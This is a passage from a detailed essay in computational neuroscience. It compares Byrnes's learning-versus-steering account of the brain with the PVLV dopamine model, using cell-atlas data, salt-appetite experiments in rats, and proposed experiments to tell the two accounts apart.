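Byrnes calls a predictor of this kind a *thought assessor* when its context includes whatever the cortex is representing, such as a plan or a memory. Deciding to eat candy can then activate the prediction of a sweet taste before any candy is in sight. He guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of assessors, each trained on a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them predicts *valence*,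 the overall judgment of whether a thought is good or bad.

Together, their outputs form a "scorecard" that reduces any thought to a standard list of quantities. The genome needs to specify only this list and the circuits that use it. The brain learns which cells in the cortex predict each item. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about hunger, pain and so on to assign the thought a valence. If the valence is good, the thought persists and can guide action, but if it is bad, the cortex replaces the thought with another.

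The Asterisk essay uses this scheme to explain social emotions. Its author imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents scientists or professional standing, so a hardwired circuit could not detect the situation. A thought assessor that had learned which situations lead to shame could trigger the feeling. The essay explains laughter the same way. Babies laugh at tickling, which combines a hint of danger with evidence of safety, and a learned predictor could extend the response to jokes and awkward silences.

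These are explanations of how such emotions could work, and the essay describes the theory's details as "far from validated". Its songbird example is weaker evidence than it seems. Dopamine cells in young birds respond to how well a sung note matches the song they are trying to copy, which the essay treats as a sign of something like a thought assessor. Byrnes is more cautious about the same kind of finding. He says the responses look like rewards for good singing, but he doesn't know what calculation produces them, or whether the bird's standard of good singing is innate or learned by listening to adults.

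The essay's better evidence comes from fruit flies. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. This arrangement could train many predictors on different signals. It makes the general design plausible, but it doesn't show that mammals have an assessor for shame.

### The case that most of the brain starts out useless

The first of Byrnes's two arguments from anatomy is that the cortex is fairly uniform. Areas that handle vision, language and planning differ in layer thickness and connections, but have similar cells in similar arrangements. Even three-layered and six-layered cortex grade into each other. If all these areas run versions of the same algorithm, their different abilities must come mostly from different inputs and training. Byrnes says he can't see how else a uniform cortex could do so many things.

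The other argument is that some of the brain's connections may be random. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They combine incoming signals into many different mixtures, which the next layer of cells can learn from. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each granule cell's connections. Fruit flies with identical genes have different connections at the corresponding stage. If the mixtures are random, evolution can't usefully set the connections of the cells that receive them, because what each mixture means isn't fixed in advance.

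This argument is strong for the cerebellum and the mushroom body but weaker for the cortex. A commenter on the post pointed out that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex tend to have similar properties, and that cells there already prefer edges at particular angles in animals that have never opened their eyes. Byrnes's theory can accommodate such cells because he allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. But this also means that a useful response in a newborn's cortex is no longer clear evidence against the theory.

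Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from years of assuming the theory and finding that it led to satisfying explanations. That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but the evidence is hard for anyone else to assess, because its strength depends on how often a less restrictive theory would have worked equally well.

Randall O'Reilly, who led the development of PVLV, shares Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch, according to an interview that Byrnes cites. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) also says that any adequate account of the neocortex must include something close to a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. This is compatible with learning from scratch but does not entail it, since a general-purpose algorithm could start from useful weights. Byrnes says that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would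 probably reject learning from scratch, because they believe that evolution gave the cortex specialised abilities.

### What the cell atlases add

Neuroscientists once expected the cortex to have an especially large number of cell types. Richard Masland, who had worked on the retina, estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells, group similar cells into types and map where each type occurs in the brain. In 2023, several teams used this method to publish atlases of the whole mouse brain. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety deep in the brain.

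In the preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, which has not yet passed peer review, Chen and Macosko (2026) use Byrnes's division to explain this pattern. They compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of neuron types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have huge numbers of neurons, but their parts mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, most nuclei (small clusters of cells) have their own distinctive types.

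They describe each trend with a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly variety grows with size. Chen and Macosko report an exponent below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. If the exponents were 0.25 and 1.25, for example, a region with 100 times as many neurons as another of the same kind would have about three times as many types if they were learning regions, and about 316 times as many if they were steering regions.

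The proposal compares the steering regions to business software, which needs separate code for every tax rule. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in order while keeping track of breathing. A circuit for thirst needs different inputs, outputs and timing, so each circuit probably needs its own kinds of cell. But a learning region can improve by adding copies of what it already has. This could help explain how the cortex in the human line doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in about six million years.

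The argument has some force, because the genome builds circuits partly by giving cells different molecular identities, so a region with hundreds of innate circuits should have many cell types. If the hypothalamus had turned out to be as uniform as the cerebellum, that would have been strong evidence against Byrnes's theory.

But a variety of cell types is neither necessary nor sufficient for hardwiring. Byrnes's criterion would allow every part of the cortex to have its own learning algorithm, and such a cortex might contain an enormous number of cell types. The fruit fly's 20 kinds of dopamine cell also serve a learning centre. Conversely, an innate map of the visual field could consist of many copies of a few cell types, with each cell's position determining what it responds to. So even if the amygdala or striatum had few cell types, that would not show that their connections start out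 useless.

Chen and Macosko include the thalamus among the areas of greatest variety but don't assign it to either subsystem. Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to help the cortex learn and compute. If much of its variety serves that function, variety is a less reliable sign of innate drives than the comparison suggests.

The exponents also depend on where researchers draw the boundaries of regions and how finely they divide cells into types. Pooling several unlike nuclei adds both neurons and types, which by itself would push the exponent towards 1. The two versions of the theory are not independent, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping during the writing. However, the atlases were not tests of his theory, so the pattern in their data is still independent evidence.

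The preprint also includes more direct evidence on hardwiring. Experimenters can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a desperate need for air in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions. When the same genetically defined cells have the same effect in one animal after another, individual learning is an unlikely explanation. This supports an innate role for those cells, but it doesn't show what most of the thousands of other cell types do.

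### Where PVLV's components fall

PVLV covers only a small part of what Byrnes divides into the two subsystems. It leaves out the cerebellum and treats most of the cortex as a source of ready-made inputs. The components it includes fit into his scheme as follows.

| PVLV component | Brain site | Status in PVLV | Place in Byrnes's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and shock signals | Lateral hypothalamus, parabrachial nucleus and similar areas | Supplied | Steering |
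| Timing signal | Orbital frontal cortex | Supplied | Learning |
| Cue and context signals | Cortex, hippocampus and sensory pathways | Supplied | Mostly Learning |
| Outcome signals to matching amygdala cells | Hypothalamus and brainstem to amygdala | Fixed | Supervisory signals from Steering to Learning |
| Cue and context connections to the amygdala | Amygdala | Learned | Learning |
| One-to-one links from amygdala to striatum | Basolateral amygdala to ventral striatum | Fixed | Innate wiring within Learning, if innate at all |
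| Timing and cue connections to patch and matrix cells | Ventral striatum | Learned | Learning |
| Route from striatum to habenula | Pallidum | Fixed | Steering in part, otherwise undecided |
| Sum of good and bad signals | Lateral habenula and its relay | Fixed | Steering |
| Relay that passes on increases | Pedunculopontine nucleus (PPTg) | Fixed | Steering |
| Dopamine cells | Midbrain | Fixed | Steering |
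| Novelty value (2010 version) | Superior colliculus | Weakens with exposure | Steering |

All the learned connections in the 2020 model fall on Byrnes's learning side, and nothing that the model places in the hypothalamus, habenula or brainstem learns. The agreement is striking because Mollick and colleagues built the model to reproduce dopamine recordings, not to find out what works at birth. But it partly results from a simplification, since they chose a version of the PPTg that does not learn.

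The agreement doesn't extend to everything PVLV keeps fixed. Its one-to-one links from the amygdala to the striatum are constant but lie entirely within the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes's criterion allows innate wiring there, but the cell atlases give a reason to doubt that these links are innate, because the striatum seems to repeat largely the same types of cell. For the genome to connect food cells to food cells and water cells to water cells, the food and water cells would have to differ in some way. They could differ in position or by a gradual chemical difference without being separate types, so the atlases don't rule out innate links, but they do make early learning a more attractive explanation.

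An amygdala cell in PVLV works much like a short-term predictor. The light is the context, the food signal is the supervisor, and the cell's activity is the output. PVLV has eight outcomes, while Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of signals. PVLV's cells predict events such as food, but Byrnes's assessors can also predict bodily reactions such as salivation. PVLV also has no stage at which the Steering Subsystem accepts or rejects the prediction before using it as a teaching signal. Byrnes's main objections to PVLV concern which part of the brain decides whether to accept a prediction.

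The amygdala fits Byrnes's criterion less well than its learned connections suggest. In an untrained PVLV model, food activates the amygdala's food cells through fixed connections, and the central amygdala passes the signal towards the dopamine cells, so the amygdala's output is useful before any learning. Byrnes could reply that this is only the supervisory signal passing through, and that the amygdala adds nothing of its own until it can respond to a cue. This is a fair reply, but the criterion would then apply to what a region adds to its inputs, which is harder to measure than whether its cells respond at birth.

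The habenula doesn't learn from scratch in either Byrnes's account or PVLV, but four of the six kinds of signal it receives in PVLV depend on learning in the striatum. In a trained animal, it would therefore respond to lights and tones as though it had learned about them. In PVLV all of that learning happens upstream, and the habenula adds up its inputs in the same way throughout training. So learned responses in a steering region don't show that the region itself learns. To show that, an experimenter would have to find that its response to the same incoming signals had changed.

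Whether the pallidum belongs to the Steering or the Learning Subsystem depends on where the learning system is taken to end. Byrnes places parts of it in the Steering Subsystem, as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, and says that other parts could belong to either subsystem, depending on what counts as a learning algorithm's output. Chen and Macosko assign the whole pallidum to the Steering Subsystem. In a comment on an early essay about dopamine, Byrnes compared the striatum to the last hidden layer of a neural network and the pallidum to the output units that collect its results, which would make the pallidum part of the Learning Subsystem. PVLV can't settle the question because it represents the route from striatum to habenula as a fixed connection, and the simulation would run identically under either label.

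Novelty value, from the 2010 version, is the only component on the steering side that changes with experience. It is strongest at the first exposure, so it doesn't learn from scratch. But the model has to track familiarity separately for each stimulus, so novelty value isn't quite a counter with a single parameter either. It may be one of the intermediate cases that Byrnes accepts in principle.

Byrnes thanked Jessica Mollick, first author of the 2020 PVLV paper, among others, for suggestions and criticism on his early dopamine essay. He has since noted that the essay contains important errors, particularly about anatomy, and refers readers to the later series for the revised theory. He still stands by the essay's arguments for why a brain would use supervised learning and more than one reward signal.

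## Who decides whether a predicted outcome is good: the amygdala or the hypothalamus and brainstem

In PVLV, a cue for food makes dopamine cells burst because the central amygdala adds up the predicted rewards and a fixed relay in the brainstem passes on any increase in the total. Hunger doesn't affect this route, which Byrnes considers one of the model's two main faults. He thinks the amygdala only predicts what is coming, and the hypothalamus and brainstem then combine that prediction with information about the body to determine whether dopamine rises or falls.

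Both accounts therefore put hardwired circuits between the prediction and the dopamine signal. They differ in what those circuits calculate, and in particular whether the result depends on the body's needs.

### The argument from salt

Byrnes's favourite example is an animal that salivates because it expects salt. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cue for salt produces the same learned prediction, and the same salivation, whether or not the animal is short of sodium.
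2. The prediction is good news for an animal that is short of sodium and bad news for one that has just eaten too much salt.
3. Dopamine should therefore rise in one case and fall in the other.
4. A fixed connection has the same effect whenever it carries the same signal.
5. So the prediction can't control dopamine through a fixed connection alone. Some circuit must receive both the prediction and a measure of the body's sodium.
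6. The hypothalamus and brainstem monitor the body's needs, so they are the natural place for that circuit.

The weak point is the assumption that the amygdala's output is the same in both states. If low sodium changed that output, a fixed connection would work. Mollick and colleagues allow for this possibility when they describe the basolateral amygdala as representing the current state of the world, "including both external and internal components". But their simulated amygdala has no dedicated input for sodium, hunger or thirst. Until there is evidence about location, it is also only a reasonable guess that the hypothalamus and brainstem decide whether a predicted outcome is good.

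If Byrnes is right, adding a hypothalamus to PVLV just before the dopamine cells would not be enough, because the central amygdala has already added its predictions together. Suppose one cue predicts food at 0.2 and salt at 0.6, while another predicts food at 0.8 and no salt. Both totals are 0.8. A circuit that receives only the total can't treat the two cues differently, however much it has to go on about the body. The weighting has to happen while the predictions are still separate:

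V = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is the strength of one prediction, and each w is what that outcome is worth to the body now. If food is worth 1 and salt is worth −1, the first cue has a value of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the animal loses sodium and salt becomes worth 1, the same cue has a value of 0.8. This calculation is possible in Byrnes's scheme because the amygdala has separate outputs to a fixed list of channels in the hypothalamus.

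The formula is only an illustration, since Byrnes treats the hypothalamus and brainstem as a black box and gives no equation for them. He also thinks the amygdala's divisions correspond to reactions such as salivating and flinching, rather than to outcomes such as food and shocks, though he calls this a minor point. He credits the 2020 paper with introducing him to the idea that the amygdala has such divisions.

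### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

The best evidence that animals evaluate a predicted outcome afresh comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). Rats learned to find a metal lever repulsive because its brief insertion into their cage always predicted an unpleasant taste, as salty as the Dead Sea. The experimenters then induced sodium depletion, which the rats had never experienced, and presented the lever again.

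On this first encounter, the rats jumped on the lever and gnawed it. Such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them, so no pleasant experience could have trained the new response.

If the rats had learned only that the lever was bad, they would have avoided it until they had tasted salt in their new state. They must have learned that the lever predicts salt, and their current need must have changed the effect of that prediction. The psychologist Frederick Toates had suggested this kind of interaction in the 1980s. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he started from the fact that food is more pleasant to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, and proposed that the effects of learned cues depend on bodily state in a similar way.

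Rats' actions can change just as quickly, so the effect is not limited to levers that they can chew. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that salt-depleted rats work harder at a response associated with salt, even if they have never been depleted before.

In the lever experiment, Robinson and Berridge found more Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells, in the ventral tegmental area and several connected regions. But Fos builds up too slowly to distinguish a burst from a pause, so the experiment doesn't establish that dopamine cells burst when the lever appeared. The rats' behaviour supports the first half of Byrnes's argument, that the value of a prediction depends on the body, but it doesn't show how that value reaches the dopamine cells.

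### What PVLV would do

None of the 12 simulations in the 2020 paper involves a change in bodily need, but the model's rules are explicit enough to predict the result. During training, the modeller would enter salt as a punishment. This would strengthen the lever's connections to the amygdala cells for that punishment and to the matrix cells that raise activity in the habenula. Eventually the lever alone would make dopamine pause.

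The modeller could then represent sodium depletion by entering salt as a reward from that point on. This would give the right response to salt itself, but not to the lever. The lever would still cause a pause, because no salt has yet arrived as a reward and so the lever has no learned connection to any reward cells. Those connections could begin to grow only after salt had followed the lever in the depleted state, a step the rats did not need.

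More training would not fully solve the problem. A simulated rat that had experienced both states would have learned to associate the lever with both good and bad salt. The lever would then activate both sets of cells, whatever the rat's sodium level, because none of its connections depends on the body's state.

The model's context units don't help on the first encounter either. The model could reasonably include a unit for "lever while short of sodium", but that unit would connect only to the extinction cells, and it would have no learned effect because it had never been active before.

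PVLV represents each outcome separately, which is part of what the experiment requires. The problem is that it also permanently assigns each outcome to the good or the bad side.

### Mollick's reply

Byrnes updated his critique with a reply from Jessica Mollick. She told him that in the PVLV model, information about the body could travel from the hypothalamus to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and from there to the ventral striatum. Byrnes accepted this correction about the route but thought the learning algorithm would still go wrong, though he said he might be missing something. He did not work out the objection in detail.

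The equations of the 2020 model can be used to check this. Suppose salt has a single set of D1 cells, whatever the animal's need, and a dopamine burst strengthens their connections. Salt causes a burst of 1 in a salt-depleted rat and a pause of the same size in a sated one. The lever has been on for one step, the salt raises the amygdala cell's input to 0.8, and the learning rate and dopamine gain are both 0.1, as in the earlier example with food. The matrix cell's connection carries a trace of 0.5.

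| State of the rat | Dopamine | Change in the lever's connection to the amygdala cell | Change in its connection to the matrix cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of sodium | Burst of 1 | 0.1 × 2 × 0.88 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Sated | Pause of 1 | 0.1 × 2 × 0.72 = 0.14 | 0.1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.05 |

With these numbers, the objection is weak for the amygdala. The lever's connection to the salt cell grows in both states, because the salt activates the cell and dopamine only adjusts how much the connection grows. With a much larger dopamine gain, the two results would differ more. The objection is much stronger for the ventral striatum, where dopamine determines the direction of learning. If a rat alternated between the two states, what it learned in one would cancel what it learned in the other, and it would end up learning nothing about a lever that always predicts salt.

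However, the route that Mollick describes could prevent this cancellation. If the prefrontal cortex sent one signal for "lever while short of sodium" and another for "lever while sated", each would have its own connection to the striatum. Learning doesn't change the connection from an inactive input, so training in one state wouldn't undo training in the other. Animals with experience of both states could learn the correct response to each. Her reply answers Byrnes's point about learning, provided that the cortex supplies these combined signals.

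The reply doesn't explain the first encounter. The signal for "lever while short of sodium" would be new to the rat, so its connections to the striatum would be untrained. The reply could work here only if the signal from the cortex already reflected that salt had become valuable. But then some circuit in the hypothalamus or prefrontal cortex would have combined the prediction with the body's need before the signal reached the striatum, and PVLV doesn't include that circuit.

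Byrnes's account explains the first encounter more easily, because it treats the link between low sodium and the value of salt as innate. The rat has to learn only that the lever predicts salt, which it can do while it dislikes salt. His account also implies a testable limit. A cue's value should reverse on first encounter only if the steering circuits already have a channel for the outcome and a way to register the need. An animal with no innate response to a particular nutrient should have to learn from experience that a cue for it had become valuable.

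Most of this explanation depends on the black box, which could produce a burst, a pause or nothing from the same pair of inputs. The account therefore doesn't predict the size of a dopamine response. PVLV specifies what every connection does, so it makes predictions about the size that could turn out to be wrong.

### Where the body's needs enter

Recordings show that dopamine cells respond to the taste of salt according to how much the animal needs sodium. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, measured the activity of these cells in six rats. A five-second tone came before each drink, which was sugar water on three-quarters of trials and salt water on the rest. Each rat did the task once in its normal condition and once 24 hours after a diuretic had depleted its sodium. Salt lowered dopamine activity below baseline in the normal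 condition, but in the depleted condition it caused a large rise, bigger than the one for sugar.

The dip in normal rats is hard to interpret because the tone usually led to sugar. A rat that received salt had also missed the sugar it expected, which would lower dopamine even if salt were neutral. The rise in depleted rats is much clearer evidence of a change in salt's value. But the same tone came before both drinks, so the experiment doesn't show how dopamine cells respond to a cue for salt alone.

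Verharen and colleagues also tested two places along the route that Mollick proposed. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex with drugs in seven rats had no detectable effect on how much salt solution they drank. Silencing the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, reduced how often rats started drinking, but salt-depleted rats still licked the salt solution about 323 times in an hour, compared with about four licks for water. The researchers concluded that the switch in salt's appeal must arise elsewhere.

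The hindbrain is one candidate. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that a need for sodium changes responses to salt in the nucleus of the solitary tract and the parabrachial nucleus, both of which process taste. For salt already on the tongue, Byrnes therefore seems to be right that the brainstem has an important role. A modeller could represent this in PVLV by changing the signals they supply to it.

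With a lever, however, the rat has to retrieve the prediction of salt from memory. The prefrontal cortex or nucleus accumbens could be essential for that even if neither is essential for enjoying the taste. Robinson and Berridge found more Fos in both the nucleus accumbens and the orbital frontal cortex, among other regions. The drinking experiments therefore weaken the case for Mollick's route but don't rule it out for learned cues.

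Salt may also be a poor test case, for two reasons. First, silencing the nucleus accumbens stopped hunger from affecting sugar drinking and thirst from affecting water drinking, but salt-depleted rats still sought salt. Salt appetite may therefore have a pathway that other appetites lack, and findings about its circuitry may not apply to them. Second, earlier experiments that Verharen and colleagues cite found that destroying the ventral tegmental area, or dopamine fibres throughout the brain, left salt appetite intact. The rats in the lever experiment might therefore have changed their behaviour through a route that does not involve dopamine, in which case we could learn little from that behaviour about what controls dopamine.

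### Other ways to combine need and prediction

Several models include the step that PVLV lacks. For example, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adjusts a cue's motivational value according to the animal's state when it encounters the cue. The model applies this to salt cues, whose value changes from negative to positive without new training.

A modeller can represent hunger by multiplying the value of food by a number between 0 and 1, so that a cue for food has little effect on a full animal. But no positive multiplier can turn a bad outcome into a good one, so modelling salt requires a rule that can change the sign of its value.

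The homeostatic model has such a rule, based on a drive that depends on how far the body is from its ideal state. In the simplest version, reward is the amount by which the drive falls. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a drink adds 3. An animal at 6 moves to 9, so its distance from the ideal falls from 4 to 1 and the drink is worth 3. An animal already at 10 moves to 13, so its distance rises from 0 to 3 and the same drink is worth −3. To apply this rule to a lever, the brain would also need to predict how much sodium the lever will bring.

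*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* places the interaction in the basal ganglia instead, a group of structures that includes the striatum. In that model, the body's state influences how the basal ganglia select actions, and it can make salt either attractive or aversive. The lever experiment requires the brain to combine need with a specific prediction, but a circuit in either the basal ganglia or the hypothalamus could do that.

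Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock's MOTIVATOR model ("Matching Objects To Internal VAlues Triggers Option Revaluations") gives the hypothalamus a role much closer to the one Byrnes wants. In Byrnes's reading, the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the reward with help from the amygdala, while parts of the prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum calculate the expected reward. The circuit then subtracts the expected reward from the reward. Information about hunger enters before this subtraction, so food can be attractive to a hungry animal and unattractive to a full one.

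Byrnes says he knows MOTIVATOR less well than PVLV and may have misunderstood it. He disagrees mainly with how it connects the hypothalamus and the amygdala, which follows Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory. In that theory, a lower level of the brain sends signals to a higher one, which assigns them to a learned category and sends back the pattern it expects. In MOTIVATOR, the hypothalamus is the lower level and the amygdala is the higher one.

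Byrnes thinks this design suits the cortex, which can't have its categories fixed in advance because it must make sense of an unfamiliar world. He sees no need for it in the amygdala, whose outputs trigger a limited set of innate reactions. In his scheme, the amygdala learns when to trigger flinching, and the hypothalamus already has the circuit that produces a flinch. He therefore doubts that the connections in the hypothalamus need to learn, although he believes they do learn in MOTIVATOR.

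He also gives an example that seems to be a problem for the matching process. Suppose a red light has repeatedly come before a shock. When the light comes on again, the animal is still calm, so the hypothalamus is sending the amygdala signals that fit a safe situation. If the amygdala's category has to match those signals, the amygdala can't easily produce fear until something else has disturbed the calm. In Byrnes's scheme, by contrast, the amygdala can change the state of the hypothalamus directly. The objection is good if he has described the matching rule correctly, though a version of the rule that gave more weight to the light than to the present bodily state might avoid it.

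### The missing connection to the habenula

The amygdala learns which cues predict punishment, so a connection from it to the lateral habenula would be the simplest way for such a cue to make dopamine cells pause. Mollick and colleagues call this the "more natural pathway" for their model, but they know of no evidence that it exists. They therefore use the matrix cells of the ventral striatum instead.

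Another reason for including matrix cells is that, in the wider theory behind PVLV, they also help the orbital frontal cortex store the outcome the animal now expects. A single episode of learning could then both cause the pause and bring the right goal to mind. This makes the detour less arbitrary, but the 2020 simulation supplies the cortical signal directly, so it doesn't test that part of the theory.

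Byrnes finds the gap unsurprising. If a prediction has no settled value until the hypothalamus and brainstem have combined it with the body's needs, the amygdala should connect to them, and they should then signal to the habenula. The amygdala shouldn't connect directly to the habenula, which treats its input as good or bad. He interprets the link from the ventral striatum to the habenula as part of the subtraction that produces the prediction error, in which the hypothalamus supplies the actual reward and the striatum supplies the expected reward.

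The known anatomy fits both explanations. The central amygdala sends many fibres to lower brain areas that control bodily reactions, as Byrnes's route requires. Byrnes notes that PVLV's summary diagram leaves out a connection from the hypothalamus to the habenula, but Mollick and colleagues mention it in their text as a possible way for food to lower activity in the habenula. They cite a 1977 anatomical study by Herkenham and Nauta both for this connection and for the lack of one from the amygdala to the habenula.

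The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Byrnes on the reward side. If predictions have to go through the hypothalamus to affect dopamine, the central amygdala should not connect directly to the dopamine cells. But tracing studies that Mollick and colleagues cite found that it does, and other studies found that stimulating it can cause dopamine bursts or release dopamine. This is good evidence that the amygdala can influence dopamine without a long indirect route.

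The amygdala's influence on dopamine cells may vary with the state of the body. Signals from the hypothalamus could strengthen or weaken that influence at the dopamine cells themselves, which are in the brainstem. Experimenters could test this by stimulating the amygdala in the same way before and after depleting an animal's sodium. They would have to stimulate only cells that respond to a salt cue, because general stimulation would mix predictions of many outcomes.

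### One dopamine signal or several

Byrnes's other main objection is that PVLV uses one dopamine signal to train predictors with very different functions. The model gets different results from that signal by assigning cells to D1 or D2 receptors in advance. Byrnes thinks this in effect builds in the assumption that cringing always goes with bad events and relaxing with good ones. Salt is a counterexample, since the same anticipatory reaction can go with a good or a bad event.

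He proposes that different groups of dopamine cells send different teaching signals, so a predictor of salt would learn from whether salt arrived rather than from whether the outcome was good. The two kinds of signal would behave as follows when the animal has not yet learned to expect salt, or when expected salt does not arrive.

| Event | General signal of good and bad | Signal for a salt predictor |
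|---|---|---|
| Unexpected salt, animal short of sodium | Burst | Predict more salt next time |
| Unexpected salt, animal sated | Pause | Predict more salt next time |
| Expected salt missing, animal short of sodium | Pause | Predict less salt next time |
| Expected salt missing, animal sated | Weak relief burst | Predict less salt next time |

The general signal reverses with the animal's need, but the signal that trains the salt predictor does not. The predictor can therefore learn about salt while the animal is sated and predict correctly later, when the animal needs salt.

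PVLV already has something similar in the amygdala. Salt would reach its own cells there through a fixed connection, and this input largely determines what they learn. In the calculation above, reversing the dopamine signal made only a modest difference. The two accounts are therefore closer than Byrnes's objection suggests. Both give each predictor its own information about the outcome, but in PVLV most of that information arrives without dopamine. Byrnes accepts that a mechanism could learn without dopamine, but he thinks experiments show that the amygdala needs dopamine to learn.

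Byrnes makes an engineering argument that separate signals would speed up learning. He compares the brain to a spaceship with one person steering and another firing the guns. If both receive only a score for the whole mission, a good pilot may learn the wrong lesson from the gunner's mistakes. Both could learn eventually, because the errors would average out over many missions, but an animal may not survive long enough.

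The dopamine cells that respond to a songbird's singing seem to provide such a separate score. Gadagkar and colleagues found in 2016 that fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine cells they studied in the ventral tegmental area project to the bird's song system. These cells signal errors in singing, while most of those that project to other movement areas do not. This is strong evidence that the brain can send a specialised dopamine signal to the circuit that needs it. But this signal is still a score for performance, whereas Byrnes's salt predictor needs a signal that gives the correct answer.

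Some mammalian dopamine cells also break the usual pattern by bursting when something unpleasant happens. Mollick and colleagues describe two small groups of these cells. One group lies near the middle of the ventral tegmental area and projects to parts of the nucleus accumbens and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Mollick and colleagues suggest that this group might help an animal stop freezing and try to escape. The other group is at the outer rear edge of the substantia nigra. In papers from 2015 to 2018, Menegas and colleagues found that these cells project only to the tail of the striatum, and the 2018 work linked them to learning to avoid threats.

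These findings, like the differences between dopamine cells that Dudhabhate and Costa describe in their 2026 review, count against a single broadcast signal. But finding a few groups of cells with different responses falls far short of showing that hundreds of signals each train a separate predictor. A burst after any threat could signal to a circuit that something dangerous has happened without specifying whether the animal should have flinched, run or held its breath.

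PVLV's unit for such cells has an unused output, but connecting it to the amygdala wouldn't meet Byrnes's objection. The habenula excites the unit, so the unit's activity is close to the inverse of the main dopamine signal. It therefore carries nearly the same information, and a separate teaching signal would need separate inputs.

Byrnes has his own explanation for the cells that project to the tail of the striatum, an area that receives signals from visual regions that recognise objects. He suggests that these regions learn where to direct attention. A lion in long grass is bad for the animal, but the visual system should spot it, so a burst from these cells could reward the successful search. This idea explains why good and bad events might have opposite effects in different circuits, but it is speculative. A simpler explanation for the link with avoidance learning is that the burst strengthens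 the act of avoiding the threat.

Separate signals also create a wiring problem, which a reader raised in response to Byrnes's dopamine essay. If the amygdala has a group of cells for flinching, those cells must send output to the hypothalamus circuit that causes a flinch. They must also receive the dopamine signal for "should have flinched", not the one for salivation. A mistake in either connection would train the wrong reaction.

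Byrnes thinks that chemical markers probably guide each fibre to its destination, much as they must guide fibres from the brain to the correct part of the spinal cord. Alternatively, he suggests, cells in the hypothalamus could fire at random before birth, sending a distinctive pattern through the dopamine cells to the amygdala. Fibres returning from the amygdala could then strengthen their connections wherever the pattern matched. Both mechanisms seem possible, but he offers them as guesses. PVLV's fixed connections between matching cells raise the same problem, so the problem doesn't favour either side.

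### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most useful test would combine the lever experiment with a recording of dopamine cells. Experimenters would teach sated rats that a lever predicts strong salt, then deplete their sodium for the first time. They would present the lever without salt, so that the rats could not learn from the salt's taste, and record whether dopamine rose or fell on the first presentation.

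PVLV as published predicts a pause, because the lever has predicted only punishment. A burst would show that the brain had re-evaluated the prediction before it affected dopamine, but both Byrnes's model and a version of PVLV with a suitable signal from the prefrontal cortex could explain that result. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have to silence particular connections while the lever was present.

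| Connection silenced | PVLV with body state entering through the prefrontal cortex | Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| None | Burst | Burst |
| Hypothalamus to ventromedial prefrontal cortex | No burst | Burst remains |
| Amygdala to hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that evaluate salt | Burst remains | No burst |

The experimenters should silence only the fibres between regions. Silencing the whole amygdala could remove the prediction of salt, which would abolish the burst under either account. They should also spare the amygdala's fibres to the relay and the dopamine cells, because PVLV needs those fibres. If silencing each connection on its own reduces the burst, the brain probably combines need and prediction in more than one place.

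An experiment with a cue that predicts shock would test the explanations of the missing habenula connection. PVLV predicts that, after training, silencing the matrix cells of the ventral striatum will prevent the cue from exciting the habenula. Byrnes's account predicts that much of the habenula's response will survive this silencing, but that blocking the amygdala's signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem will reduce it.

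Testing whether there is one dopamine signal or several requires measuring dopamine where the fibres end. Experimenters could give the same rats unexpected salt before and after salt depletion, and measure dopamine in both the ventral striatum and the parts of the amygdala that predict salt. A single broadcast signal should reverse in both places. If dopamine reversed in the striatum but rose in the amygdala in both states, dopamine there would signal that salt has arrived whether or not the rat wants it, as Byrnes's salt predictor requires.

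## Whether the hardwired parts are fixed and the learned parts start blank

In both PVLV and Byrnes's division, the amygdala and ventral striatum learn, and the hypothalamus and habenula don't. Experiments on rats and mice cast doubt on this split. Connections from the hypothalamus to the habenula strengthen while mice learn to avoid a shock, and rats need certain hypothalamic cells to learn that a sound predicts food. Parts of the amygdala can also trigger responses that the animal apparently never had to learn.

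### Stronger connections into the habenula

The pathway from the lateral hypothalamus to the habenula is useful before any training. Lecca, Meye and colleagues (2017), in *Aversive stimuli drive hypothalamus-to-habenula excitation to promote escape behavior*, found that foot shocks and puffs of air excited habenula cells in mice, and that the hypothalamus contributed to the shock response. According to *The lateral habenula as a master regulator*, a review, silencing this pathway made the mice slower to escape but left the habenula's resting activity unchanged. PVLV can accommodate a pathway that is useful before training, since it sends punishment signals to the habenula through a fixed connection.

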